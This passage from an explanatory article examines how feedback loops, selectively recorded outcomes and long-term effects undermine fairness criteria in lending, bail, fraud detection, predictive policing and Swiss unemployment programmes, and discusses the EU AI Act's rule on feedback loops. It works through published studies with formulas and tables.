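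All of this requires estimating what would have happened without the intervention to people who received it. Coston and colleagues rely on three assumptions to do this. Investigating one family must not affect another family's outcome, every call must have had some chance of not being investigated, and the records must contain everything that influenced both the staff's decision and the outcome. They call the last assumption "untestable". If staff investigated some calls because the caller sounded frightened, and nobody wrote that down, those children were in more danger than their files showed. The model would underestimate the risk to them, and collecting more files of the same kind would not reveal the error.

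Without that assumption, the files give only a range for the share of group B's low-income applicants who would own a home without a loan. Before the system, 70 percent of these applicants got no loan, and 30 percent of those became homeowners, which is 21 percent of all low-income applicants in the group. The other 30 percent got loans, and anywhere between none and all of them might have become homeowners without one. The share is therefore between 21 and 51 percent. After the approval rate rises to 90 percent, the range widens to between 3 and 93 percent. The change in decisions does not alter the criterion, but it leaves almost no evidence about whether it is met. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) develops this kind of analysis for various fairness measures and calculates how large a violation of an assumption must be before a measure becomes uninformative.

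### Retraining until the model is stable

An organisation could instead accept that its predictions change outcomes, and keep retraining the model on new data until it stops changing. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if no other model fits the data it produces any better:

θ_PS = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ_PS)

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, a measure of prediction error. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself:

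θ_PO = argmin_θ E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

One of their examples, about a biased coin, translates easily to a bank. Suppose half the applicants have steady incomes and half have irregular incomes. When the bank gives everyone the same terms, 70 percent of those with steady incomes repay, as do 30 percent of those with irregular incomes. The bank then offers better terms to applicants with a higher predicted chance of repaying. As a result, each percentage point above 50 in the prediction raises the actual chance of repayment by a fifth of a point, and each point below 50 lowers it by the same amount.

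The first model predicts that 70 percent of applicants with steady incomes will repay, but with the better terms 74 percent do. The retrained model predicts 74 percent, and 74.8 percent repay. Retraining eventually settles on the stable model, which predicts 75 percent for steady incomes and 25 percent for irregular incomes, exactly matching the repayment rates. The optimal model predicts 83 and 17 percent, although only 77 and 23 percent repay. Its average squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 instead of 0.188) because its predictions move the two groups' repayment rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when they are closer to certain.

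Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Stability is easier to verify because doing so requires only the data the model itself produces, whereas verifying optimality requires comparing the model with every other model, each on the data it would produce.

Retraining works in the bank example because the feedback is weak, so each round removes four fifths of the remaining error. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge. For example, suppose a hospital treats every patient whose predicted risk of returning is at least 50 percent. Its patients have identical records,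 and they always return if untreated and never return if treated. A model trained on untreated patients predicts that all will return, so the hospital treats them all and nobody returns. The next model, trained on those results, predicts that nobody will return, so the hospital treats nobody, all the patients return, and the cycle repeats.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) points out that such thresholds are common in medicine and education, so the early guarantees exclude many real systems. Even where a stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once the model's influence on the data passes a certain level, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known.

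The solution in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) is to choose at random among several models. A suitable mixture is always stable on average, no matter how the predictions affect the data. Finding one used to require deploying a great many models, and a large platform may manage only a few dozen deployments a year. Farina and Perdomo's method needs far fewer, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the precision required.

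In the hospital example, one stable mixture is a random choice between predicting 50 percent and predicting slightly less. On average, half the patients return, and no single prediction would have had a lower squared error. However, half the patients also miss out on a treatment that always works.

### Why a stable model need not be fair

In all of these results, stability means only that retraining cannot reduce the model's error on the data it produces. A stable model can still treat groups very differently.

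Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a simple formula for the stable prediction. Suppose the average outcome for people with features x is s(x) + β(x) × h(x), where h(x) is the prediction, β(x) is the strength of the feedback, and s(x) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, which Hardt calls the stable signal. The stable prediction is then

s(x) / (1 − β(x))

Suppose a lender predicts the risk of default for two groups, and the risk in both would be 30 percent if the predictions had no effect. In group A, each predicted percentage point of risk adds 0.2 points of real risk through higher interest rates. In group B, where people have less savings to absorb the extra cost, it adds 0.5. The stable predictions, which match the risk they help produce, are 37.5 percent for group A and 60 percent for group B. The whole difference between the groups comes from how much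 the lender's predictions raise their risk.

Hardt also proves that if β is the same for everyone, retraining with a penalty on large predictions converges to a multiple of the stable signal, even when the feedback is strong. This helps only to the extent that the signal is fair. For the hospital algorithm that used cost as a label for need, the stable signal would include the lower spending on equally ill Black patients.

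Feedback can also act through people's features. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which applicants' true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Members of one group can inflate their scores considerably, while members of a smaller group barely can. Repeated retraining to guard against inflated scores raises the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, where it settles. The model then classifies everyone in the first group correctly but only 88 percent of the second, where it refuses about 24 percent of qualified people and makes no other mistakes.

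Adding a standard fairness penalty at each round of retraining may not help, because it can stop the process from converging, as Jin and colleagues show. They propose other mechanisms that keep the process stable while reducing differences between groups in average error and participation.

### Forecasting the effect on people's lives

Zezulka and Genin object that even counterfactual criteria evaluate predictions, although what happens to people matters more. Another example from Coston and colleagues supports this objection. A second school offers tutoring to both boys and girls, but the tutor helps only boys. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring satisfies the counterfactual criterion, but more girls than boys still fail the exam.

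Zezulka and Genin therefore propose prospective fairness, which means forecasting how a policy will change inequality in outcomes before anyone deploys it. For a group g, their forecast is

P_post(Y | g) = Σ P_pre(Y | g, x, d) × P_pre(x | g) × P_post(d | g, x)

where the sum runs over all features x and decisions d. The first two factors come from existing records, and the third describes how the new policy will make decisions. For the home loans, the forecast is that ownership in group B will rise from 75 to 87 percent, compared with 84 percent in group A. An audit of predictive values would report only that the system had become less reliable for group B.

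The forecast depends on five assumptions:

- Consistency: the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the decision the person actually received.
- Unconfoundedness: the records contain everything that influenced both decisions and outcomes, as Coston and colleagues also assume.
- No unprecedented decisions: the policy gives people only the options that others with the same features received before.
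- Stable effects: each option works as well as it used to for people with the same features.
- No feedback: the mix of people stays the same, which sets aside the effect of decisions on their later qualifications.

### Long-term unemployment in Switzerland

Zezulka and Genin applied this method to Swiss records from 2003 on about 100,000 unemployed people aged 24 to 55. They kept the 64,296 people from the German-speaking cantons and ran their simulations on half of them. In that half, 43.6 percent of women and 39.7 percent of men were long-term unemployed, meaning they stayed out of work for 12 months after a programme began or would have begun.

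Caseworkers could assign people to one of six programmes or to none. The researchers estimated that vocational and computer courses each reduced the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. They estimated that job-search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points. Yet 5,868 people in the simulation data had attended a job-search programme, and fewer than 900 had attended a vocational or computer course.

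The simulated employment service predicts each person's risk and uses it to decide who gets a place first. The Belgian version starts with those at the highest risk. The Austrian version gives priority to people between the 30th and 70th percentiles, on the theory that help is wasted on people with very good or very bad prospects. The service then assigns people either at random or to the available programme with the best estimated effect for them. Zezulka and Genin ran every combination with ordinary risk scores and with scores constrained towards either demographic parity between women and men or equal opportunity.

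The table shows long-term unemployment under the Belgian version with the best available programme for each person. The gaps come from unrounded rates.

| Places | Constraint on the risk scores | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual policy in 2003 | – | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Same number | None | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Same number | Demographic parity | 40.8% | 36.8% | 3.9 |
| Same number | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
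| Five times as many | None | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Demographic parity | 36.0% | 33.3% | 2.6 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The unconstrained scores violate both criteria, since they predict long-term unemployment for more women than men. But a high score gets a person help sooner, so women receive more of the places in effective programmes and the gap shrinks. The constraints bring women's scores closer to men's, which divides those places more evenly, so more of the gap remains. The same happens under the Austrian version, which also does not lower overall unemployment more than the Belgian one.

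In Zezulka and Genin's own figures, with five times as many places, the overall long-term unemployment rate is 34.6 percent without a constraint and 34.5 percent with either one. This doesn't support their statement that the constraints undermine efforts to reduce long-term unemployment overall. The constraints change who benefits, and men do slightly better under them. Choosing programmes by their estimated effect makes a much bigger difference to the overall rate, lowering it by about 1.5 points compared with random assignment, and by 3.7 points when there are five times as many places.

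These results come from simulations, and the differences are less than one percentage point when the number of places stays the same. Zezulka and Genin did not account for the uncertainty in their estimates of how well each programme works for each person. Unconfoundedness is more plausible here than in most studies, because the records include caseworkers' assessments of their clients. The assumption of stable effects is weakest for the most striking results, which assume five times as many places. For example, if a computer course helps people mainly by putting them ahead of other applicants for the same jobs, its benefit will shrink as more people take it.

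The effect of fairness constraints on gaps in outcomes depends on what a high score leads to, and Zezulka and Genin don't claim that the constraints always widen those gaps. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025), which also studies Swiss employment programmes, applies fairness conditions to the assignments instead of the risk predictions. Zezulka and Genin recommend designing such policies so that their effects can be measured afterwards, for example by assigning some places at random. This would also preserve a comparison group of people who did not get a place. The home-loan officers nearly lose that group when they approve 90 percent of low-income applicants.

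## When the system decides which outcomes are recorded

A lender can observe repayment only among people it lends to, so its decisions determine which outcomes it records. Even if borrowers behave as before, those records may no longer be a sound basis for checking or retraining the system. This is the other way premise 4 can fail.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers call labels selective when a decision-maker sees outcomes only for people who received a certain decision. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends on bail only if a judge releases that defendant. A bank that blocks a suspicious account application never learns whether the applicant was honest.

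Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Loop*, classify feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision affects. A high interest rate that causes a default affects the outcome. With selective labels, the decision affects only the next model's data, which over-represents the people the last model favoured.

Missing outcomes affect some fairness criteria more than others. The lender can check demographic parity without any outcomes, and predictive parity using only the outcomes of approved applicants, which it has. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also depend on how many refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender doesn't know.

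### An audit that every lender passes

The obvious shortcut is to measure equal opportunity on the approved applicants alone. But the true positive rate among them is

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, Ŷ = 1) = 1

because everyone in this calculation was approved. The rate is 100 percent in both groups whatever the lender does. A lender that approves 900 repayers from group A and one from group B passes. The false positive rate is 100 percent for the same reason, so the lender also passes a test of equalized odds.

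*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this for equal opportunity. It also shows that for two other measures, equality among accepted people doesn't guarantee equality in the whole population. One of these measures is the share of each group that would repay. A lender can pick applicants so that 80 percent of those it approves in each group repay, even if the groups' overall repayment rates would be very different.

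### Filling in the missing outcomes

The lender could instead train a second model to predict what the refused applicants would have done, and combine these predictions with the real outcomes of the approved ones. Valdrighi and colleagues work out how far this moves the measured gap from the true one. For a group g, let r_g be the share of applicants the lender refuses, and let ε_g be the average error of the predictions for them (predicted minus true). The measured gap in repayment rates is then

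measured gap = true gap + (r_B × ε_B − r_A × ε_A)

For equal opportunity, the error multiplies each group's true positive rate:

measured rate = true rate × (1 − r_g × ε_g / q_g)

where q_g is the share of the group that counts as repayers once the predictions are filled in.

Suppose the predictions are right on average for group A but miss most of the refused repayers in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
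|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 500 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 400 | 240 |
| Refused | 500 | 700 |
| Refused, predicted to repay | 100 | 60 |
| Refused, would in fact repay | 100 | 240 |
| True positive rate, approved only | 100% | 100% |
| True positive rate, predictions filled in | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate, in fact | 80% | 50% |

In group B, r is 0.7 and ε is (60 − 240)/700, or −0.257, so their product is −0.18. With q at 0.3, the formula multiplies the true rate of 50 percent by 1.6 and gives 80 percent. The lender therefore appears to satisfy equal opportunity exactly, although the true gap is 30 points. The same error makes group B's repayment rate look 20 points lower than group A's, when the real difference is 2 points.

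An algorithm may therefore reduce the measured gap through prediction errors. The lender can rule this out for repayment rates by keeping both the measured gap and the error term below half the gap it will tolerate. Equal opportunity requires stricter limits.

The lender can't observe the error term because it concerns people the lender refused. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate it from similar people whom earlier versions of the system accepted. If applicants with short credit histories make up 30 percent of the refused and 10 percent of the accepted, each accepted applicant with a short history counts three times. This works only if everyone who might be refused had some chance of being accepted by the earlier versions. It also assumes that the files contain everything that influenced both the decision and repayment, an assumption that Coston and colleagues called untestable.

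### Testing the method on simulated borrowers

Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm called SELLF on this result. It uses reinforcement learning, improving its decisions by trial and error. Training penalizes it when the measured gap is too large and when the people it accepts become too different from those it refuses. The second penalty makes it approve some doubtful applicants, whose outcomes improve the predictions.

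The researchers tested SELLF in three simulations that started from real data but used invented rules for how people change. In the lending simulation, a borrower's credit score rose by one point after repayment and fell by one after default. Three existing methods for limiting unfairness or enforcing constraints left gaps of 30 to 41 points between groups' true positive rates, similar to the 38-point gap left by a method designed only to maximize profit. The three methods measured fairness only among accepted borrowers, where the gap is always zero, so there was nothing for them to correct. SELLF reduced the true gap to 3 points. One of the existing methods reduced it to 5 when the researchers gave it everyone's real outcomes.

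This fairness cost SELLF roughly three fifths of the profit. Each simulated lender started with 1,000 units of money. The profit-seeking one finished with about 1,625 and SELLF with 1,246.

SELLF did less well in the other simulations. In one based on the COMPAS data, it reduced the gap in accuracy between black and white defendants from 9 points to 5. No method ended with more than its initial 1,000 units, an amount that jailing everyone would have preserved. In a simulation of Brazilian school admissions, no method came close to the target gap of 5 points, and SELLF's gap of 12 was only slightly smaller than the profit-seeker's 15. A version of SELLF that never accepted the least promising applicants still kept the lending gap at 5 points, so the method tolerates some violation of the requirement that everyone has a chance of being accepted. The simulations did not test decisions that depend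 on information missing from the files.

### Treating refusals as proof

Many banks fill in the missing outcomes more crudely. When they block an application because they suspect fraud, they record it as fraud and train the next model on that label. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studied the consequences using over 500,000 applications to open an account at a large bank, about 1 percent of which were fraudulent.

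Researchers trained four models, one month apart, and labelled as fraud every application that an earlier model had flagged. They set each model's threshold so that, by these labels, it would wrongly flag 5 percent of honest applicants. By the original labels, the first model flagged 8 percent of honest older applicants and the last flagged 30 percent. Honest people whom one model flagged became examples of fraud for the next, which then flagged more people like them.

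The gap between older and younger applicants also widened, and the bank's own figures would have understated it. When each age group had its own threshold, set to equalize error rates on the recorded labels, the true error rates still tended to drift apart. Dropping earlier data brought the apparent error rate closer to the true one but seemed to widen the gap between the groups.

### Patrols that create their own records

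Predictive policing systems use records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime mainly where they patrol, so each decision affects the records used for the next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses the simplest case, a police force with one officer and two districts. Its criterion is that each district should receive patrols in proportion to its share of crime.

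The model represents the records as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two districts. Every day, the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The officer records nothing about the other district that day.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 percent of the time in district A and 20 percent in district B. B should then get two thirds of the patrols. The urn starts with 10 balls of each colour, and the table shows the average results if the force sends out 100 patrols per round.

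| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 43 | 57 | 4.3 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 38 | 62 | 3.8 | 12.4 |
| 4 | 35 | 65 | 3.5 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 68 | 3.2 | 13.6 |
| 6 | 30 | 70 | 3.0 | 14.1 |

B's share passes the correct figure of 67 percent between rounds 4 and 5, reaches about 90 percent after some 65 rounds, and approaches 100 percent in the long run. B gains both because each patrol there finds more crime and because it gets more patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that the district with more crime always ends up with all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10 and 11 percent.

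The force always divides its patrols in exact proportion to the balls in the urn, so, judged by its own records, it satisfies the criterion in every round. An auditor who compared patrols with recorded crime would therefore find no violation.

If the two districts have equal crime rates, neither ends up with all the patrols, but the patrols need not converge to an equal split. A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution that depends only on the starting balls. If the old records hold 60 incidents for A and 30 for B, A's share will average two thirds across repeated runs, however long each run lasts.

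Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on patrols. If reports match the true crime rates and the system gives them the same weight as officers' discoveries, the urn in the example settles at 73 percent for B. The reports prevent runaway feedback, but 73 percent is still more than B's 67 percent share of crime.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that discards some of the discovered crimes. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the crime to the urn only if the two balls' colours differ. In round 6, when B gets 70 percent of the patrols, the system keeps 30 percent of the 14 crimes found there, about 4.2, and 70 percent of the 3 found in A, or 2.1, which matches the true ratio of two to one. Survey statisticians use the same principle when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled.

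The researchers also tried the correction on PredPol, a widely used commercial system, by filtering its input without altering its program. They simulated patrols for drug crime in two parts of Oakland, California, one of which should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols. PredPol's predictions varied greatly between runs, while the corrected ones stayed around that figure, though with a lot of noise. The correction assumes that patrols in every district find crime in proportion to how much there is. If officers search people more aggressively in one district, the filtered records will still exaggerate crime there.

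### Oakland and Los Angeles

The Oakland data came from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which examined what PredPol's published algorithm would do with police records of drug crime. To estimate drug use without relying on police data, Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the police records were concentrated in two mostly non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many drug arrests as elsewhere.

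The algorithm would have sent police to black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in the two groups. Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would record 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Over a simulated year, the algorithm's predictions showed crime as increasingly concentrated in those places.

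According to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol responded that it leaves drug crime out of its forecasts because police enforce drug laws selectively. The simulation therefore shows what would happen if a city fed such records to the algorithm, not what happened in a city that used it. The 20 percent figure was also an assumption.

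Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used data from real patrols. Between 2011 and 2013, officers in three Los Angeles police divisions received a daily map with 20 small target areas. The areas came from either an algorithm or a human analyst, selected at random, and officers weren't told which. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

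The racial makeup of arrests was nearly the same on analyst days and algorithm days. In the Southwest division, for example, black people accounted for 66 percent of arrests on analyst days and 67 percent on algorithm days. Inside the target areas, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those areas had more reported crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts' maps did not immediately change who was arrested across these divisions. It is weaker evidence about the target areas, where there were few arrests. In Southwest's target areas, the black share of arrests was 70 percent on analyst days and 76 percent on algorithm days, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on stops and searches, and that arrests may have been biased on both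 kinds of day. In the published version, they disclose that two of them co-founded and direct PredPol.

The design could also have missed a feedback loop. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random in the same places, so crime recorded on either kind of day could influence later maps of both kinds. A loop that built up over the months could have changed both sets of maps in the same way, leaving no difference between the days to detect. A loop is less likely, though, when the algorithm uses crimes that residents report. If patrols deter burglars, residents report fewer burglaries in the patrolled areas, and the algorithm may then send patrols elsewhere.

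More recent work doesn't settle the matter. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigated PredPol, pointed out that the Oakland study involved no actual predictions. According to *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), The Markup found that predictions were often far more frequent in neighbourhoods that weren't predominantly white. This shows where the software predicted crime, but not how much crime there was or whether the imbalance grew. The 2026 paper also notes that there is little research on how accurate maps of predicted crime are.

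*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore using crime records from 2019 and 2020. It found feedback loops with both PredPol and simpler maps of crime hot spots. PredPol amplified bias faster but was fairer and more accurate on average. Patrols shifted mostly towards White neighbourhoods, the opposite of what Lum and Isaac found in Oakland. The direction of a loop evidently depends on the city and on which crimes are recorded.

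### Learning about the people who were refused

The most direct remedy is to accept a random sample of the people the system would refuse, which researchers call exploration. The lender in the earlier table could approve 70 of the 700 applicants it refuses in group B. About 24 would repay. From this sample, the lender could estimate its true positive rate in group B at between 43 and 60 percent, far below group A's 80 percent, a gap that the completed records hid.

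The experiment would also lead to about 46 defaults. If a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns, the experiment loses as much as 114 repaid loans earn, while the lender's ordinary business in both groups earns only as much as 160. Borrowers who default are also left with debts and damaged credit records. Smaller trial loans would reduce the damage, but people may repay a small loan when they couldn't repay a large one. For bail, exploration means releasing people whom a judge considers dangerous and who could then harm other people.

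Courts may already have a substitute, because some assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges are more lenient than others. The economists Arnold, Dobbie and Hull have used this variation to study racial discrimination in bail decisions. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants from one group. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 reoffend (10 percent), and the lenient one releases 900, of whom 135 reoffend (15 percent). Extending a straight line through these two points to a judge who releases everyone gives a reoffending rate of about 17 percent. Roughly 833 of the 1,000 would therefore not reoffend, and the strict judge released 540 of them, or 65 percent. Equal opportunity can then be tested by comparing this percentage with the same figure for another group.

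This method requires no extra risk, but its estimate depends on how one extends the line. The lenient judge's figures alone show only that between 13.5 and 23.5 percent of all defendants would reoffend, because nobody knows whether the 100 who stayed in jail would have done so. The method also needs judges who differ in leniency. If a court replaces their judgment with one algorithm and a fixed threshold, that variation disappears, and the method can no longer be used to check the algorithm.

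Prediction is the easiest remedy because it requires no new decisions about anyone. But it can't reveal that refused applicants differ from accepted ones with the same files, as they did in group B. A lender could predict most of the missing outcomes and check the predictions by accepting a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. The sample would only need to be large enough to detect errors that matter.

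### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

The rule was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording. It now applies from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

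The amending regulation also lets organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. For organisations that only use a high-risk system, it specifically mentions cases where outputs influence future inputs. But it doesn't require them to look for such bias, and knowing a refused applicant's group doesn't show whether they would have repaid.

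*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in Article 15 more generally. A lender may use a fixed model for a year and then train a new one on the loans the old one approved. The wording of the feedback clause leaves unclear whether such a system "continues to learn". Neither model learns while in use, but the feedback loop is the same as if one model had updated itself every night. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their lifecycle, but a lender that measures accuracy only on approved applicants could report a good figure while failing to identify most of the refused applicants who would have repaid.

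## Long-term effects on the people judged

Decisions can change people's later qualifications. For example, repaying a loan builds a credit history that strengthens a borrower's next application, while defaulting weakens it. This is the slowest way for premise 4 to fail. Such changes alter the base rates and features that a fairness criterion depends on, and can also cause a rule intended to protect a group to harm it. Researchers study both problems as long-term fairness, meaning fairness judged over many rounds of decisions that change the people they affect.

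### How one loan changes a score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, proposed a model of a single round of lending. Each group g has a distribution of credit scores, π_g(x), the share of the group with score x. The lender's selection policy, τ_g(x), is the chance that it approves someone with that score. An approved applicant's score then changes by Δ(x) on average, while refused applicants keep theirs. The average score of the whole group changes by

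Δμ_g = Σ π_g(x) × τ_g(x) × Δ(x)

where the sum runs over all scores. Suppose a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default costs 150. If ρ(x) is the chance that someone with score x repays, then

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x)) = 225ρ(x) − 150

A loan leaves a borrower's score unchanged on average when ρ, the chance of repayment, is two thirds. Lending to people with a lower chance of repaying reduces their group's average score. For example, a loan to someone with a 60 percent chance lowers that person's score by 15 points on average.

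The lender in the earlier examples loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at a 75 percent chance of repayment. A lender that cares only about profit therefore stops approving riskier applicants well before its loans would start to harm borrowers. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender never lowers a group's average score as long as its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'.

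Suppose 9,000 people apply from group A and 1,000 from group B. One unit of gain is what the lender earns from one repaid loan.

| Applicants | Chance of repaying | Average score change from a loan | Lender's average gain per loan | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | +52.5 | +0.6 | 6,300 | 100 |
| Middling | 70% | +7.5 | −0.2 | 2,700 | 450 |
| Weak | 30% | −82.5 | −1.8 | 0 | 450 |

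If the lender approves the best applicants first, a group's average score change depends only on the share of the group it approves. Liu and colleagues call the graph of this relationship the outcome curve. For group B, the curve rises to 8.6 points at an approval rate of 55 percent, when every strong and middling applicant has a loan. It then falls, crosses zero at about 65 percent, and reaches −28.5 if everyone gets a loan. Liu and colleagues call a fall in the average score "active harm", and use "relative harm" to mean that the group does worse than it would have under a lender that sought only profit.

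### When a fairness constraint lowers scores

The table compares three lenders. Each one maximises its profit, but the second must also satisfy equal opportunity and the third demographic parity.

| | Profit only | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in A | 6,300 (70%) | 6,300 (70%) | 6,300 (70%) |
| Approved in B | 100 (10%) | 550 (55%) | 700 (70%) |
| True positive rate in A | 75% | 75% | 75% |
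| True positive rate in B | 17% | 75% | 83% |
| Defaults in B | 10 | 145 | 250 |
| Lender's gain from B | +60 | −30 | −300 |
| Average score change in B | +5.3 | +8.6 | −3.8 |

Equal opportunity helps group B here because it makes the lender approve the middling applicants, who gain from a loan on average. Demographic parity makes the lender also approve 150 weak applicants, whose losses outweigh everyone else's gains.

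The third lender could have equalised approval rates by approving fewer people in A, but this would have cost it more. Lowering both rates by one percentage point would save it 18 units by rejecting 10 weak applicants in B, but lose it 54 units by rejecting 90 strong applicants in A. If the groups were the same size, the lender would approve 55 percent of each, and B's average score would rise by 8.6 points. Demographic parity is therefore most likely to cause harm when the disadvantaged group is small.

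Equal opportunity can also cause harm. Suppose the 2,700 applicants in A whom the lender refuses have a 10 percent chance of repaying. The lender's true positive rate in A is then 95 percent, and matching it in B means approving 918 people, which lowers B's average score by about 22 points. The constraint can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. If B had 400 strong applicants and 600 with a 10 percent chance of repaying, a lender interested only in profit would approve the 400 and reach 86 percent of B's repayers, compared with 75 percent of A's. The lender could then equalise the two rates at the least cost to its profit by turning away 50 of B's strong applicants. Liu and colleagues show that either criterion can raise a group's average score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the score distributions, group sizes and the costs of default.

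Average scores also don't show individual losses or what people bought with their loans. Under equal opportunity, 135 of the 450 middling borrowers in B default and lose 150 points each. Under demographic parity, B's average score falls, but 450 people in B receive and repay a loan, compared with 90 under the profit-only lender. Someone who counts repaid loans instead of points could reasonably conclude that demographic parity was good for the group.

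### The credit-score experiment

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 credit scores from 2003, using the same gain of 75 points and loss of 150. They compared black and white borrowers. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of the black group. Equal opportunity had about the same effect as seeking profit alone, and neither lowered the average.

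When a default cost the lender ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered the group's average credit score. The lender then breaks even only at a 91 percent chance of repayment, so it makes few loans, and a constraint can raise lending considerably before it does harm. Fairness constraints also help in a wider range of cases when a lender underestimates a group's scores, because it then lends too little to that group.

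Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the constraint and maximising the disadvantaged group's average score directly, subject to a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. In the example above, such a lender would approve the same 550 people in B as under equal opportunity, giving up 90 of its 3,840 units of profit. The lender needs a reliable forecast of how loans change scores to do this.

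### Many rounds of lending

After one round, the lender faces different applicants. Suppose a repaid loan turns a middling applicant into a strong one, and a default turns any applicant into a weak one. The equal opportunity lender keeps the thresholds that gave it a true positive rate of 75 percent in both groups. In the next round, the rate is 71 percent in A and 67 percent in B. The lender's own loans have caused it to stop meeting the criterion, although its rule and the way people repay are the same as before.

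It could restore equality by adjusting its thresholds every year. D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues simulated lenders that do this over many rounds and found that true positive rates can be equal in every round but unequal over all rounds combined. Srinivasan (2020) explains this result in *ML-fairness-gym*, a post about the software they used. The invented figures below show how this can happen.

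| Repayers approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Year 2 | 100 of 200 (50%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
| Both years | 740 of 1,000 (74%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) |

Most of B's repayers applied in the year when the lender was strict. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. An auditor would pass the lender when checking each year separately, but not when checking the whole period together. The formula for equal opportunity doesn't specify a period, and doesn't need to when the population is fixed.

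Whether a fairness constraint helps or harms a group in the long run depends on how its members respond to decisions. VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* reports on a 2020 paper that distinguishes a "leg-up" effect, in which acceptance helps people become or stay qualified, from a "lack of motivation" effect, in which acceptance weakens their reason to do so. Suppose 80 percent of the people accepted this year are qualified next year, compared with 50 percent of those refused. Raising a group's acceptance rate from 40 to 70 percent then raises its qualified share from 62 to 71 percent. If instead 50 percent of those accepted and 80 percent of those refused are qualified next year, the same change lowers the qualified share from 68 to 59 percent. The researchers concluded that the same constraint can have opposite effects in different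 situations.

### Planning ahead under a fairness constraint

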